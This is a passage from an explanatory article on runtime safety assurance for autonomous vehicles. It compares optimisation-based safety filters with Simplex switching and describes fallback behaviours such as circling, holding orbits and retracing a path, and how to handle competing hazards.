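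Another option is a filter that solves a small optimisation problem in every period to find the safe command closest to the planner's. If the planner commands an acceleration of 2 and the highest safe value is 0.5, the car accelerates at 0.5 instead of braking hard. Hobbs and colleagues expect this to eliminate abrupt switching but require more computation. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering, meaning rapid changes of command, among the drawbacks of safety filters and favours Simplex for systems with little computing power. A team would have to test both approaches on its own vehicle.

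### Vehicles that cannot simply stop

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can circle in a region without obstacles. A spacecraft near another one can enter an orbit that keeps it at a safe distance without engine power. Hobbs and colleagues treat such repeating paths as safe fallback states. A drone that inspects underground mines, one of Farrell and colleagues' case studies, needs a longer fallback. If it loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands.

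Sometimes a system faces several dangers at once that require different fallbacks. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One design has a separate guard for each danger and responds to the most critical first, so the aircraft pulls up and may cross the boundary. A combined guard could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues report that combining guards greatly increases cost and development time.

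Circling also uses fuel, so it is safe only for a limited time. If an aircraft has fuel for 40 minutes and the nearest runway is 15 minutes away, its guard has to send it to the runway within 25 minutes, or sooner if the wind might slow it down.
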